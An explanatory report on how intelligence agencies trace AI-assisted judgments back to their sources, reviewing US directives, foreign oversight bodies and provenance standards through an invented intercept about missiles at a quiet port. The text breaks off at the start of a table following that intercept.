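# Audit trails and unusual data in AI-assisted intelligence analysis

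## How intelligence judgments are made and where AI now enters

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats into written judgments for people who have to act on them. Intelligence agencies now use AI to sort, translate, search and summarise incoming material and to draft text. When they do, a reviewer must be able to trace each judgment back to the information behind it, through every human and automatic step. The system must also handle rare or strange inputs without losing them or giving them too much weight. The second requirement depends on the first, because an analyst cannot judge an odd report without knowing where it came from and whether other reports that seem to confirm it share its origin.

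A source item is a single piece of incoming information, such as an intercepted message, a satellite image, an agent's report or a news article. A finished product is the written assessment that reaches a decision-maker. In *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes the process between the two as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect information and interpret it. They can therefore rarely check a finished product against the world, and can only ask what it is based on.

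### From source item to finished product

Agencies usually describe intelligence work as a cycle. CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a briefing for children, lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. *What is Intelligence?*, from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American agencies, gives much the same sequence under slightly different names. Review, which comes between analysis and dissemination, is important but is not a separate step in either account.

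Direction means deciding what the customer needs to know. Collection then brings in source items, which ODNI sorts into six disciplines: intercepted signals, imagery, human sources, open sources such as newspapers and the internet, geospatial intelligence (imagery combined with map data), and technical measurements of the physical traces left by weapons and events. The items have different histories: a radar reading comes from a known sensor at a known time, while an agent's report may repeat information that passed through several people.

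Processing makes this material usable. People or machines transcribe recordings, translate documents, pick out objects in images and file the results where analysts can find them. Each operation creates a new version of the item, and most later readers see only that version. An analyst who reads an English translation of a transcript of a phone call is two steps away from what the speakers said.

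In analysis, someone weighs pieces of evidence against one another and reaches a judgment. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the evidence as incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory, and quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." According to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group, a typical intelligence product makes one central argument and supports it with a small number of strong pieces of evidence. Most of what an agency collected on the subject therefore never appears in the text, and a person or a machine has to decide what does.

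Judgment begins earlier than the diagram of the intelligence cycle suggests. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes, argues that choosing which information to credit is already analysis, and that collectors do it all the time but leave only a patchy record of it in the finished product.

The agency checks the draft through internal review. Petersen (2005), in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, drew on more than thirty years at the CIA to recommend three levels of review. The drafter's immediate supervisor, who knows the subject best, checks the facts, the descriptions of sources and whether the drafter has considered all the relevant evidence. A middle manager examines the assumptions, the gaps in information and the questions nobody asked. A senior officer, who is not an expert, reads the draft as its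 audience will.

Some of the errors Petersen wants reviewers to catch are very small. For example, a source may say that a country is trying to acquire a technology, while the draft says the country has acquired it. The analyst might have good reasons to believe this, but it is then the analyst's judgment and goes beyond what the source reported. Petersen also thinks higher levels of review are unlikely to notice such a slip, which leaves the author and one supervisor almost entirely responsible for it. Later products can make the problem worse by repeating a judgment without its caveats, as seems to have happened, in Petersen's view, with analysis of Iraq.

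Dissemination delivers the result to the president, military commanders, Congress and other customers as a paper, a map, a briefing or a digital page. As The Cipher Brief points out, this product leaves out much of the reasoning, including alternative explanations the analyst considered and doubts about particular sources. Its contributors have a commercial interest in a replacement for the traditional report, but their description matches the worry about lost caveats raised by Petersen, who was defending the traditional report.

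### What AI does in this work in 2026

Most current uses rely on computer vision or language models. Computer vision finds and labels objects in images. A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. On its own, it composes answers from patterns it learned in training and does not look anything up. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search. The system fetches documents that match the question, and the language model answers from them. The SCSP study notes that this improves the answer and makes the model less likely to infer something false from the patterns in its training data. RAG also appeals to agencies because the fetched documents are source items that analysts can open and read. Its weak point is the search, because the model cannot take account of a document that the search did not fetch.

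Agencies first used AI in the early steps of the intelligence cycle. In October 2024, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation listed triage (sorting items by how urgently they need review), translation and transcription as the agency's uses of AI (Ewbank 2024). Agencies were more cautious at that time about using AI for drafting and reasoning. SCSP found that analytic managers in the United States and Australia had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

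The growing volume of data is one reason agencies wanted help from AI. Bredenkamp (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses pictures and maps for the American government, expects its incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Its analysts use computer vision from a programme named Maven to detect objects automatically, so they can quickly decide which images deserve attention. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven also points analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time. Software therefore already helps determine what counts as unusual before a person has seen the picture.

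In 2026 the CIA announced plans to use AI well beyond triage. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help to draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with the standards of the profession and flag trends for people to examine. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reported that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), Ellis plans to have these assistants in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, within a decade.

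Ellis disclosed at the same event that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One wrote only that AI generated the report, but Semafor wrote that no human was involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico story, called the report fully autonomous. None of the three says what the report was about, who chose its source items or whether anyone reviewed it before it went out, so the public evidence shows only that AI generated it.

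By June 2025, the NGA was already circulating AI-generated intelligence so routinely that it had designed a standard notice for it. Its then director, Frank Whitworth, quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, said the notice indicates that the product "has not been touched by human hands". He thought it important for commanders and the president to know this. Such a notice identifies who or what made the product, but does not show which images the system used or what it passed over.

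Since then, agencies have moved towards using more AI and adopting it faster. In June, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency would take "smart risks" with new technology and correct course as it went, because no approach is free of risk. He also announced a drive to standardise the agency's data, which helps traceability because a system can follow an item across several databases only if they identify it in the same way. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, planned a reorganisation with a new centre for AI, to begin in October 2026 and reach full operation in January 2027.

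CIA leaders say that people will still make the decisions. Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and Ratcliffe said that only people can decide which path to follow. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because an assistant that ranks the morning's messages, fetches the documents and writes the first draft of a key judgment shapes the choice before the analyst makes it, even if the analyst reads every word of the draft.

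Opinions differ most clearly over review. SCSP recommended automating portions of the workflow and singled out review as a stage with a lot of human redundancy. Petersen thought the problem with review was its quality, not its number of layers, and that a second reader adds something because reviewers at different distances from the subject notice different things. Both can be partly right. Software may well be more consistent than a tired supervisor at comparing two texts, such as checking whether a draft says "acquired" where the source says "attempted to acquire". It is harder to check whether everyone in the office has shared a mistaken assumption for ten years, and an AI system that learned from the office's past reports might reproduce that assumption.

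Some officials expect these steps to merge eventually. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), written in a personal capacity for the CIA's in-house journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should run at the same time, with teams of people and AI adjusting as new information arrives. In the second of its three phases, AI would also "synthesize new data to fill gaps". If this generated data is stored with collected data and not clearly marked, an analyst could cite a system's guess as an observation.

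### Provenance and the audit trail

Provenance is the history of a piece of information, including where it came from and what people or software did to it. For an intercepted message, it would include when and where the message was intercepted, what software transcribed it, and which person or model translated it. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that lets a reviewer reconstruct the work later. It might show that a triage system ranked the message low on Tuesday, that an analyst found it on Thursday while searching for something else, and that a supervisor removed it from the draft on Friday.

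Traceability, the ability to follow a statement in a finished product back to its source items and processing steps, depends on both provenance and an audit trail. Provenance documents where each item came from, but a reviewer also needs the audit trail to see why the analyst used those items and not others. An audit trail alone would not show that two of the cited reports came from the same official. The Cipher Brief describes a design that combines the two by attaching to each item its source, the system action that surfaced it and the decisions analysts made about it. Official rules already require part of this. With a similar record, a reviewer could establish what "no human involvement" meant for the CIA's first AI-generated report.

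### Unusual inputs and the two ways to mishandle them

An edge case is an input that is rare or unlike the material developers used to build or train the system. It may be true, mistaken or planted. For example, an agency might intercept one message saying that missiles have arrived at a normally quiet port that handles fish and cement, while no other source mentions weapons there. The analyst then faces a common difficulty, because the message could be any of four things.

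- It could be a true report of a rare event. Missiles have arrived, and nothing in the files resembles the message because nothing like this has happened at the port before.
- It could be an error or a corrupted record. Somewhere in processing, the software joined two messages, and the name of the quiet port became attached to a delivery at a naval base.
- It could be a planted falsehood. Someone who suspected that the agency was listening sent the message for it to hear.
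- It could be an ordinary fact in a form the system was not built for. Dockworkers at the port have a nickname for a type of refrigeration unit, and the translation model, which has seen very little of their dialect, renders it as "missile". The recording is sound and the speakers are honest.

A system that measures only how unusual a message looks would probably treat all four alike, but they call for different responses: a warning to decision-makers, a correction to the database, an inquiry into who sent the message and why, or a phone call to a linguist. The wording will not always distinguish them, since a competent deceiver would write the same message as a truthful witness. Provenance helps, because the original recording would reveal the nickname and the processing history would show that messages had been joined. Deception is harder to detect, but it helps to know who sent the message,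 over which channel, and whether that channel has been reliable before. Even a planted message is worth keeping, because it suggests that an adversary knows about the interception and wants the agency to look at this port, or away from another.

One mistake is to discard an unusual item. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent a memo to headquarters and the New York office, warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools and recommending a survey of such schools. The 9/11 Commission later found that no manager at headquarters had seen the memo before the attacks, and that the New York office took no action on it.

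The opposite error is to give the item too much weight. An Iraqi defector codenamed "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim became a main support for the American case for war in 2003, although it rested almost entirely on this one man, whom American analysts had not been able to question properly. He later admitted that he made it up.

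People made both mistakes without AI. The SCSP study argues that analysts who collate evidence by hand are likely to miss a key item, perhaps the one that contradicts their argument, and that a language model would help because it can hold far more material at once. This is an advantage when the mistake is discarding evidence, since a system that had read every memo in the building would have read the one from Phoenix. It is less certain that the system would have ranked the memo high enough for a manager to see it, because in the summer of 2001 the memo was one odd theory among a great many routine papers.

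The port message would meet the same hazards in a modern agency. Software transcribes and translates it, a triage system ranks it, and a RAG assistant may or may not retrieve it when an analyst asks what has happened on that coast this month. The analyst may never learn of the message if the assistant leaves it out. If it is included, the draft may state as fact that missiles have arrived at the port, even though the agency's only evidence is that one message.

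## What the rules require to be traceable

An American analyst who uses the message about missiles at the quiet port in a finished product has to tell readers where it came from, how reliable it is and how much the judgment depends on it. Most of these duties come from Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs), which ODNI issues for all American intelligence agencies. The current versions of ICD 203, on analysis, and ICD 206, on sourcing, date from 2015, long before agencies had language models. ICD 505, on AI, followed in January 2025.

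### Standards for analysis and sourcing

According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons prompted Congress to pass a law in 2004 that required agencies to evaluate their products, including how well they express uncertainty. The first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) replaced it.

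ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including factors such as possible deception, the age of the information, the technical details of its collection, and the source's access and motives. Analysts must also separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. A draft that changes "attempted to acquire" to "acquired", the error that worried Petersen, breaks this rule.

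Analysts express likelihood in fixed terms tied to percentages. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. Likelihood concerns the event, while confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate, and analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst might judge it unlikely that missiles are at the port, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one translated intercept. A reader who saw only "unlikely" could not tell whether the agency had good evidence against the report or almost no evidence.

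Analysts must also assess plausible alternative explanations, particularly when an improbable event could have serious consequences, and acknowledge significant information that conflicts with their judgment. They should name indicators that would change their minds. These duties are the best protection American rules give to an unusual source item, but they help only if the item reaches an analyst.

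ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote identifies the originator and the date, and includes an identifier that lets a reader with the right access find the document. The current version of the directive dates from 22 January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*.

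This makes a judgment traceable to its sources, but does little to make the steps in between traceable. Analysts should cite the most original source usable for analysis, which is normally good practice because it brings the reader closer to the evidence. But if an analyst relies on a language model's summary of forty reports, the endnotes would point to the reports and could leave out the summary. A reader could not tell from the endnotes how many of the reports the analyst had read.

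The endnotes also contain little about what the analyst left out. ICD 206 allows a second, optional kind of reference for background reading, but to avoid exhaustive lists, analysts may not use it solely to show how widely they searched. An item that an analyst considered and rejected may therefore not appear in the finished product unless it was significant enough to count as contrary information.

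The rules are also weak on circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but come from a single origin. ICD 206 describes a short statement in which the analyst explains the sources' strengths and weaknesses and which of them meaningfully corroborate one another. A reader would expect this statement to disclose that two reports about the port came from the same dockworker. ODNI strongly encourages the statement but does not require it.

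Agencies must keep, for at least one year, a record of any cited source that could change or disappear. If a product's judgments are meant to hold for a stated period, agencies must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The examples in ICD 206 include the transcript of a chat session. The drafters presumably meant chats between people, but the wording also fits an analyst's session with a language model. The product stays on file as a document of record, so someone reviewing an old judgment may have the full text but be missing some of the evidence.

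In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with the sources within 30 days. It can also request an exemption for a whole type of product when operational conditions would consistently prevent compliance.

ICD 206 applies only to types of product that agencies designate, and it defines an analytic product as one that an agency's analytic component created and the agency reviewed or validated. Read literally, the sourcing rules would not cover a report that an AI system generated and nobody reviewed. It is unclear whether this was true of the CIA's first AI-generated report.

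Each agency evaluates its own products against ICD 203, and ODNI runs separate reviews and reports the findings to Congress. An independent ombuds within ODNI hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Outsiders can read the standards but know less about how strictly reviewers apply them. The document describing ODNI's scale for grading products did not appear to be public when van Gelder (2019) examined the scale in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*.

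### Citing AI as a source

ODNI partly closed the gap around AI on 2 December 2024 with a standard, ICS 206-01. It covers citations of publicly available information, commercial data and the intelligence that analysts derive from them. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide for open-source analysts, notes that the 2017 version did not mention AI.

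An analyst who uses an AI tool must now cite it in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust the result. Pangea Research explains that the tool's name is not enough because a language model's summary depends on the version, the wording of the request and any standing instructions. Similarly, the objects that a computer vision system finds depend on its training images and the confidence threshold for reporting a match. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for this work, reproduces an example citation that includes the request.

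A reader can use a citation of this kind to assess the tool, but may not be able to repeat the result. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and its developer may withdraw the version the analyst used. An agency would therefore need to keep the output as well as the citation. ICS 206-01 could cover this, because it requires agencies to keep a record of a rapidly changing source for at least a year if the source shaped the product's conclusions.

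The standard also helps guard against circular reporting. When a commercial provider did not create the data it sells, the citation should identify the original owner or creator, where the data is hosted and what the provider changed. For example, two data services might each report unusual lorries at the port after buying the same social media post. Readers who saw only the services' names could mistake them for two independent sources, but full citations would show that both reports came from the same post.

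The standard applies to all-source analysis as well as to products based only on open sources, according to a retired Army intelligence officer quoted by Federal News Network. But it covers only public or commercial material. An analyst has clear instructions for citing a language model's summary of newspaper articles, but the only published rules for relying on a machine translation of an intercept are the general ones in ICD 206.

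Agencies should also minimise sharing "unevaluated" open-source data, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. This should stop some rumours from spreading as intelligence. It could also delay a true but strange report, because nobody can evaluate it quickly and the people who might recognise it work in another agency.

### ICD 505, clause by clause

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, three days before the change of administration in January 2025. It covers AI that intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. Each agency appoints a chief AI officer, and another chief AI officer sets direction for all the agencies. Its main traceability duties, and the wording that limits them, are as follows.

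| Clause | What agencies must do | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| D.4.b | Establish who answers for unexpected, inaccurate or biased outputs, and respond to them | Corrective action "as needed" |
| D.4.c | Make AI auditable and audit it periodically | No interval; the agency audits itself |
| D.4.d | Track the provenance of AI throughout its life and register each model | The community's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains |
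| D.5.e | Test AI for unexpected shifts in performance | The agency decides how often |
| D.6.b | Tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced data | Exceptions for operations, security and the protection of sources and methods |
| D.6.b(2) | Enable staff to review, challenge, reject or replace AI findings | "When appropriate" |
| D.7.b | Keep data traceable between AI inputs and outputs | "To the maximum extent practicable" |
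| D.7.c | Design AI so that staff can comply with ICD 203 and ICD 206 | "When relevant" |

The provenance clause concerns the history of the AI model. The registry is an inventory of models across the agencies. A reviewer could use it to find out which model translated the port message, but not which recording the model translated or which reports an assistant put beside it. The traceability clause (D.7.b) covers the link to those sources, and it has the weakest wording of the main duties.

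Some flexibility makes technical sense because a language model learns from so much text that nobody can usually connect a sentence in its answer to particular passages in its training data. A RAG system, however, can record which documents it fetched before it answered. Whether keeping this link is practicable therefore depends on which system an agency chose to buy or build. ICD 505 contains no test of practicability, and an agency does not have to write down why it could not keep the link.

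The duty to inform recipients is similarly hard to apply because of the word "substantially". The duty plainly covers a report that a language model wrote, and the NGA's notice about untouched products would satisfy it. It is less clear whether it covers a report by a human analyst after a triage system ordered the analyst's morning reading. In either case, recipients must be told only that AI was involved, not what it did.

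Staff can use their power to challenge an output only if they have something to compare it with. An analyst who doubts a translation can check it against the recording, but if a search assistant never fetches a message, the analyst has nothing to show that it is missing. Yet under ICD 505, people remain responsible for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI.

ICD 505 groups unexpected outputs with inaccurate and biased ones, and agencies must respond to performance outside the expected range and mitigate it where needed. In edge cases like the port message, however, a surprising output may be either an error or a true report. A technician who treats every surprising output as a fault might adjust the system until it no longer reports missiles at fishing ports. The directive does not require such adjustments, but it also does not require anyone to ask whether the surprising output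 was true.

The rules only partly cover synthetic data. ODNI's chief data officer must set minimum standards for documenting artificial or filled-in data that developers use to train AI. Grunspan and colleagues propose that AI generate data to fill gaps in intelligence. The standards would not by themselves solve the problem with this proposal, because the generated data would go into analysis as well as training. Recipients would have to rely on the notice that AI produced the data.

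Secrecy also complicates review. If a model could reveal classified material it has been exposed to, its outputs normally take the most restrictive marking on any of that material. Staff may choose a lower marking when existing guidance supports it. Without such guidance, the colleague most likely to notice an error in a harmless summary could be barred from reading it.

ICD 505 has three exemptions. The first covers products that an agency is testing to decide whether to acquire them, provided nobody uses them in operations. The second covers AI that a parent department supplies, if the agency neither uses it for intelligence nor hosts it on intelligence networks. The third covers free public AI that an agency has not modified and uses lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. For this public AI, the audit, registration and traceability duties do not apply, and only the clause on risk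 management does.

Agencies can also grant themselves waivers from minimum risk-management practices. They must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days and keep an inventory, but the directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require anyone to publish them. Waivers cover only those practices, so an agency could not use one to drop its audit or traceability duties.

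### What remains in force in 2026

The risk management clause in ICD 505 took its restrictions on the use of AI and its minimum safeguards from two documents of 24 October 2024, National Security Memorandum-25 and a companion framework on AI governance. Agencies had to carry out impact assessments consistent with both. President Trump replaced the two documents on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The new text does not name the framework, but that phrase almost certainly covers it.

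ICD 505 itself appears to remain in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, its list of current policies, still includes it, with a notice that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with presidential direction. The clauses on audits, registration and traceability do not depend on the 2024 documents, so they should still apply. The risk management clause, the only one that covers free public AI, has lost the source of its minimum requirements.

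In an earlier amendment, ODNI revised ICD 505 to reflect several orders that Trump signed on his first day in office, including the one that revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The amended directive still refers to the revoked order when it explains how agencies appoint chief AI officers.

NSPM-11 called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Agencies must then revise their own rules to match. It is unclear whether the officials responsible have issued the policy, and a classified annex could contain further requirements.

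Speed is the memorandum's main theme, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and says the memorandum removes guardrails. But in one of the two essays in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. He points to the principle that people in the chain of command answer for their use of AI, though he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to apply it. In the other, Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as an attempt to pursue both speed and safeguards.

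Horowitz's reading fits the provisions on human responsibility better than it fits record-keeping. NSPM-11 calls for testing, monitoring and "rigorous oversight", but does not require audit trails, provenance or a link between inputs and outputs. Those requirements now depend mainly on ICD 505 and whatever replaces it.

ODNI has published little to fill the gap. In March 2026, its *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* said that it was developing a policy framework, governance and standards to speed the adoption of AI, a plan also covered in Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October.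 He is therefore responsible for intelligence directives and also helps to shape the presidential policy those directives must follow.

Congress requires the Director by law to maintain AI policies for the agencies, and a presidential memorandum cannot remove that requirement. The summary in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026) indicates that these policies must follow ODNI's ethics guidance and its rules on matters such as documentation and audits. The Director still has a great deal of choice about how demanding the policies are.

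### The United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union

The American rules cover AI in detail but leave most of the checking to the agencies. Under ICD 505, an agency audits its own systems and its own staff can verify the results, although inspectors general and congressional committees oversee the agencies. Britain and Canada give more of this work to independent bodies, under laws that are not specific to AI.

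In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the post of Investigatory Powers Commissioner, which only a current or former senior judge can hold. The commissioner's office audits, inspects and investigates how the intelligence agencies use surveillance powers, and agency staff must give it the documents and information it needs. An inspector could therefore ask how an AI system searched a large set of intercepted messages. But the inspector would mainly be checking whether the agency acted lawfully, and a lawful search can still miss an important message.

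British standards for the quality of analysis come from inside government. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post created after Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on Iraqi weapons, promotes common methods and a scale of probability terms much like the one in ICD 203. Much as in the United States, the analysts' own profession is responsible for the quality of their reasoning.

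Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a wider remit. Since 2019 it has been able to review any activity of the country's security service and its signals intelligence agency, as well as national security work in other departments. It has access to classified information, except cabinet confidences, and can examine whether an agency's use of its powers was lawful, reasonable and necessary. Its recommendations are not binding, but its reviewers could follow a judgment across several agencies, which would be difficult for an auditor who works for only one.

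The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. For high-risk civilian systems, the Act requires automatic logs of events and a design that lets people oversee and override the system. An intelligence service that bought the same software only for national security would not have to meet these requirements under the Act, though national law might still impose them. If a police force later used the system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act could apply to that use.

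### Which duties a reviewer could check

Some American duties leave direct evidence of compliance. A reviewer with access can see whether an endnote contains a working identifier, whether a model is in the registry, whether the agency reported a waiver within three days and whether a product has a notice about AI. Compliance with other duties is a matter of expert judgment, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an alternative explanation was plausible enough to include or whether a source description was fair.

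Duties with qualifications are the hardest to enforce. A reviewer who finds no link between an AI system's inputs and its answer has not yet found a breach, because the agency can reply that keeping the link was impracticable. If agencies had to record their reasons at the time, a reviewer could at least test those reasons. People outside the agencies can check almost none of this.

The port message shows a larger gap. Suppose a search assistant fails to retrieve it, and the analyst writes that there is no sign of weapons on that coast. Every endnote could still be correct. Even a perfect link between the assistant's inputs and its answer would not reveal the omission, because the message was never among those inputs. A reviewer would need a record of what the system searched and what it ranked too low to return.

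Testing under ICD 505 could miss the same failure, because agencies test for unexpected shifts in performance, and a system that has always mishandled the dockworkers' dialect would show no shift. NSPM-11 addresses the problem more directly by calling for robust AI, which it defines as AI that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including conditions its developers did not intend it for. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could include rare dialects and other edge cases, though the memorandum does not specify them.

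Of these rules, only ICD 203 requires anyone to weigh improbable explanations and contrary information, and its duties fall on the analyst. None of the published provisions requires a triage or search system to keep an unusual source item where the analyst can find it.

### How much to disclose

The case for fuller disclosure rests on treating an AI tool like any other source. Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access, its accuracy to that source's reliability, and its known failures to the source's limitations. An analyst would not cite a human source without describing these. If the comparison holds, there is little reason to confine detailed AI citations to public and commercial data, since a translation model that misunderstands a dialect will do so in both intercepts and online videos.

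The first objections to detailed disclosure are that it takes time and makes a product harder to read. Timeliness is one of the five standards in ICD 203, and a warning is of no use if it arrives after the missiles have left the port. A president who has to read about model versions and search settings may miss the main point. Detailed disclosure could also help an adversary who obtained the product work out which system to deceive. In NSPM-11, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI, but it gives no figures for how much of the delay came from documentation.

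ICD 203 and ICD 206 apply whatever tools an analyst uses, so an unsupported judgment violates them whether a person or a language model drafted it. But the rules assume that the analyst knows how the draft was written, and an analyst may not know this when an assistant wrote it.

Much of the disagreement concerns what should appear in the finished product, but an agency can keep a much fuller record than it prints. Software can record searches and model versions automatically, taking little of analysts' time. ODNI saw the value of separating the record from the product in 2015, when it called on agencies in ICD 206 to give authorised readers electronic access to cited sources without adding more text. The objection about security is harder to answer, because a complete record of which messages an agency read, believed and ignored would be extremely valuable to a foreign service that stole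 it.

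## Recording each step from source to finished product

The record behind a finished product has to show how several people, and software from several suppliers, handled a source item, and it has to remain reliable for reviewers years later. Most of the methods for building such a record come from outside intelligence, mainly from scientific computing and website security.

### Entities, activities and agents

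The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model of provenance that many later systems extend. The model uses three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a recording or a paragraph. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as when someone translates a transcript. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

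Relations connect these types. When software translated the intercepted message about missiles at the quiet port, the translation (an activity) used the transcript (an entity) and generated an English text (another entity). The software (an agent) acted on behalf of the office that runs it, and the office keeps some responsibility for the result. W3C calls this relation delegation.

An entity has fixed features, so a changed item can count as a new entity. W3C's example is a car in Boston and the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge. If a linguist corrects the translation of the port message, the corrected translation should therefore get its own identifier and a link to the version it replaces. If a database overwrote the old text, an earlier product that cited it would now cite words its author never saw.

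W3C's model also distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, W3C would not normally treat the painting as derived from that paint. Similarly, a language model may receive ten passages and write a sentence that depends on only one of them, or on none. Software can log with certainty which passages it supplied, but establishing which of them shaped the sentence is much harder.

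### What to store at each step

The general model has no specific terms for prompts or model settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them for AI agents that work alongside ordinary scientific software. The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a language model uses scores from a physics simulation to choose how to print. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can spoil later layers. The system records the model's prompts and answers in the same graph as the sensor data, so an engineer can trace a faulty layer back to the decision behind it, or trace a decision forward to everything it affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link from the printer's sensors was not yet finished.

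Errors spread through intelligence work in much the same way. A mistranslated word can pass into a summary and then into a draft. A full audit trail for an AI-assisted product would need at least the following.

- For the source item: its identifier and version, when the agency collected and received it, and its handling restrictions, which determine who may see it and what they may do with it.
- For transcription and translation: the text before and after, the person or software responsible, the software's version, and any words it marked as uncertain.
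- For each search: the exact query, the state of the document index at that moment, the filters and access rights in force, the passages retrieved and the passages passed over, with their ranks.
- For each use of a language model: the whole prompt, including standing instructions, the model's version and settings, and the complete output.
- For human work: each substantive edit, with the text before and after it, and the suggestions that the analyst rejected.
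- For approval: who approved which version, when, and on what conditions.

The passages a search leaves out are the hardest of these to store, because every search leaves out nearly everything the agency holds. A practical compromise is to save the ranked list to some way past the cut-off and preserve the index so that a reviewer can rerun the search. The reviewer can then find out, for example, that the assistant read only the top ten results and the port message ranked sixtieth.

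A model's settings also affect its output. "Temperature", for example, controls how much a model varies its wording, so a reviewer who repeats a request at a different temperature may get a different answer. In their first implementation, Souza and colleagues recorded the model's name, provider and settings. They recorded only an identifier and a name for the agent that called the model, although their design allows for version histories.

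Recording each step depends on shared identifiers. ICD 504, an Intelligence Community directive on data management, requires American agencies to describe their data in a common catalogue and to apply common tags once officials have established them. Agencies must also manage electronic data so that people and software can audit it. They have to tag older data only as far as practicable, so an audit trail may well break at an old file.

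Human edits are another weak point. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models do not specify how to represent corrections, accepted suggestions, rejected alternatives or a person's validation of an answer. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) finds a similar gap in newer standards, which focus on model calls and AI agents' actions and omit the user's own assessment. Both papers propose their own formats, and stressing the gap helps justify them. An agency could also record an edit in plain PROV, as an activity by a person that produces a revised text. But unless suppliers agree on how to describe rejected suggestions, a reviewer will struggle to search for them across several systems.

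Entries in the trail also differ in how reliable they are as evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies links by how they were created. Software records an instrumented link as a step runs, such as the fact that a search returned the port message. A person or a model adds an inferred link afterwards, such as a judgment that the message supports a sentence. A declared link is an AI system's own report, such as a citation it wrote into its answer, and Wang and colleagues consider this the weakest kind. If a trail stored all three in the same format, a reviewer could treat a model's citation as if software had recorded it as an instrumented link. Logging a citation also does not establish that it is accurate.

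### The port message, from intercept to sentence

The table follows the port message through an invented but plausible week. Each step produces a new entity with its own label.

| Step | Who or what acted | Result | What else the trail holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Radio receiver | R1, the recording | Channel, time, handling restrictions |
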